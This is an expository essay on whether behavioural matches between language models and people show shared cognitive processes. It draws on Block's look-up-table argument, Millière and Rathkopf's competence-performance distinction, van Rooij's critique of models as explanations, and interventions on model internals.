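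A regularity in behaviour can also come from the material a system handles rather than from how the system works. Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits electrical pulses. Double pulses usually come before single ones, except after one longer pattern. An engineer could build a circuit that does the same and learn almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code. The double pulse is I, the single pulse is E, the longer pattern is C, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German words, the regularity would disappear without any change to the wiring.

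Matching behaviour is especially easy to misread in language models. A model can show a human bias simply because the bias is in its training text, so the match alone is no reason to think that the bias has the same cause in the model as in people.

### A conversation from stored replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a look-up table that could hold a conversation, to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

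Block's machine takes its replies from a list of conversations. The number of conversations that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite, and a team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types that conversation's second sentence. Each time the judge answers, the machine picks at random from the conversations that match everything typed so far and types the next sentence, until the hour is up.

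The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block argues that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His example is stronger than that of the two adding programs, because the machine would pass every possible test of up to an hour, not just the ones somebody tried.

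Block argues that his example only has to be possible, because he is using it to refute a definition. His own rough calculation suggests that nobody could build it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The calculation implies that a real system that can converse about anything for an hour cannot be storing all the conversations, so it must be working out at least some replies from smaller parts. This rules out pure storage, but not a mixture of storage and other methods. Block suggests a modest store of conversations combined with simple tricks, such as picking out the word "father" and replying with a stock question about fathers. He thinks this might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. A psychological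 test of a few dozen items is much easier to pass than an hour of open conversation, so memorised answers and shortcuts remain serious alternative explanations for a system's success on such a test.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine shows in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner workings. If correct, the reply would weaken Block's case against the definition. It doesn't help anyone who has seen only a sample of a system's behaviour, since the sample may not include the behaviour that reveals a lack of intelligence.

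Block thought a system could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose minds run on very different mechanisms. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out certain processes, such as replaying stored conversations, but allows many others.

### Why the inference is safer between people

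We never observe other people's thinking directly either, so we infer it from their behaviour. Without such inferences, most of psychology would be impossible, and nobody could work out how a child subtracts. Anyone who accepts these inferences about people needs a reason to be more cautious about models.

Before a test begins, we already know that two people have the same kind of brain and went through a similar development. Evidence from one person, such as eye movements or the effects of a brain injury, therefore bears on how another person probably works. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the methods of experimental psychology rely on assumptions like these, and that we have no prior reason to expect them to hold for language models. According to Shah and Varma, models learn from far more text than any child hears, while children also learn through several senses and from having a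 body. Lappin suggests that people cope with limited memory by filtering out information that a model keeps.

The effect of this background is easy to calculate. Suppose that a respondent who uses the human process passes a certain test with probability 0.9, and one who uses a different process passes with probability 0.3 (all figures invented). A pass then triples the odds that the respondent uses the human process. If those odds start at 19 to 1 for another person and 1 to 9 for a model, the probabilities change like this:

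| Probability of the human process | Before testing | After one pass | After four independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 95% | 98% | 99.9% |
| A language model | 10% | 25% | 90% |

After the same result, we are nearly certain about the person but still doubtful about the model. Passing more tests can overcome that doubt, but only if the tests are independent. If a model could pass all four with the same shortcut, the last three add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 25%. The starting odds are a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement about models is about those odds.

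People who share the same biology may still solve the same problem in different ways. Most adults remember that 7 + 2 is 9, while many young children work it out by counting.

### Failures and successes can both mislead

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Millière and Rathkopf, who draw on Firestone's account, illustrate the distinction with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails from anxiety.

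A model may succeed by using a shortcut, as Llama 2 probably did on the faux pas stories, or fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure, as the dispute over grammatical judgements showed. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers consider both possibilities when they test people but almost only the first when they test language models, whose failures they treat as evidence that the ability is missing.

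Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, because it is unclear whether a model "knows" anything. But ideal conditions must not include too much help, since almost any system will succeed with enough of it. A model that is given the answer in its prompt, for example, has shown no competence. They therefore accept an obstacle as an excuse for failure only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. Experiments can test the first condition, but the second can be hard to agree on, as the dispute over counting in letter-string analogies showed.

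### Two anthropocentric errors

Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of always treating failure as incapacity *auxiliary oversight*. A model may also fail because the question is awkward or because it has too little computation available before it has to answer. They describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat an internal calculation many times without writing anything. In one test sentence, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps but has to get larger jars because something was too big. Given the same question, Huginn favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

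Another cause is interference between processes in the same network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and later formed a general method for adding. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers made it perform worse on new sums. During that time, there was no simple answer to whether it was "really" looking up answers or adding.

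The other error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different method from people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that has learned a general way to add can add, however strange its method. A giant table of memorised sums would not qualify, because it could not handle new ones. Their argument agrees with Block's view of the Martians. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) places the idea in a longer tradition in which scientists already apply cognitive terms to bees and octopuses, on the assumption that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures.

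One objection is that human cognition is the proper standard, because human thought is our only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point. But if we define an ability to include the human way of achieving it, models lack that ability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

A better argument for caution is that we know from long experience where human methods work and fail, but know much less about unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 beat people on the digit matrices, but no longer did when Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell. A difference in method is therefore a good reason to test a model more widely, but not to assume that it will fail.

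### Whether a model of behaviour explains it

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues object to treating a trained system as a theory of how people think just because it behaves like people. They call such systems "decoys" that give us a distorted picture of ourselves. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, and they value AI as a source of formal concepts, proofs and simulations for building theories.

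Part of their case is a mathematical proof that creating human-like cognition by training on human behaviour is intractable, meaning the required computation grows too fast for any realistic system. This is the more vulnerable part because the proof has to cover every pattern of behaviour that its definitions allow, including patterns with no useful structure. Real human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the hardest of these patterns.

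Their argument about explanation does not depend on the proof. We cannot infer a process from a behaviour just because we know that the process produces it, as the adding programs show. Van Rooij and Guest, who returned to the subject in a 2026 paper announced by Radboud University, compare such models to tide tables, which can predict high water to the minute without mentioning the Moon. Pylyshyn had made a similar complaint decades earlier. He wrote that an explanation has to identify the properties that produce the behaviour, and separate what is fixed in the mind from what varies with the task and with what a person knows. Without that, a model might predict well, "but then so would a multiple regression equation" (Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception?*, 1978).

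Shah and Varma take nearly the opposite position. They hold that prediction matters more than explanation when researchers apply these models to cognition, and that success on many tasks builds confidence about the next one. That confidence is reasonable when the next task resembles the earlier ones. Someone who had learned the Morse box's patterns from a million English words would predict the pulses for the next English word well, but would make mistakes on the first German word. An explanation of how the box works would have let them anticipate those mistakes.

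A stronger reply is that theories built by hand often cover only simple laboratory tasks. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that psychology needs more realistic tasks if its findings are to generalise, and that models which learn can be part of the resulting theories. For example, Francis and colleagues found that people made very different moral judgements about the trolley problem in virtual reality than when they read about it. A theory of how people answer written stories may therefore explain little of moral judgement, and a language model that gives the same answers has matched people only on the written version of the task.

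Researchers can also use a model to test an explanation even if the model is not itself an explanation. One system that succeeds at a task without a certain mechanism refutes the theory that the task requires it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give an example from visual reasoning in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Their results suggested that feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, might not be necessary, although others had proposed that it was. People may still use feedback, and only experiments on people can show how they do the task.

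Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a model does not explain human cognition just because it behaves like people. This is compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's view of ability. A network that adds by a general method that people don't use can still add, and it is chauvinism to deny this because the method isn't human. But the network is a poor account of how children add, because such an account has to describe the method children use.

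### Evidence from inside a model

Anyone with an open-weight model's files can read and change every number in it, which nobody can do with a living brain. Suppose a network answers 7 + 2, and partway through its calculation a researcher finds activity that seems to represent 8, as would be expected if the network were counting up from 7. The researcher can then replace that activity with the pattern for 5. If the network is counting and has one step left, it should answer 6. If it still answers 9, the activity probably wasn't part of how it reached the answer.

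The change is essential because finding the 8 is weak evidence by itself. Millière and Rathkopf cite research showing that investigators can decode a feature from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does. They see a risk that researchers will find human-like steps because they went looking for them. An intervention can also mislead if it pushes the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so it helps to repeat the intervention with many sums and check that unrelated answers stay the same.

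Internal evidence of this kind could show whether a model memorised an answer or calculated it, or that a model that answered wrongly had the correct answer available internally until something else overrode it. Such evidence is harder to use for judgements of blame or character, because researchers have not agreed on which steps to look for. Shah and Varma doubt that current methods, which focus on low-level mechanisms, describe models at the right level for comparison with human thought. Outside researchers also cannot apply these methods to closed models.

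Even with a complete account of how a model does a task, a researcher cannot claim process equivalence without also knowing how people do it, and for most tasks psychologists still disagree about that. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the usual evidence, such as response times and verbal reports, cannot decide between rival computational accounts of human thought unless the states those accounts propose correspond to types of brain state. Pylyshyn was more optimistic. He thought psychologists could work out a hidden process from converging behavioural evidence, much as scientists learned, without "looking inside", why water freezes.
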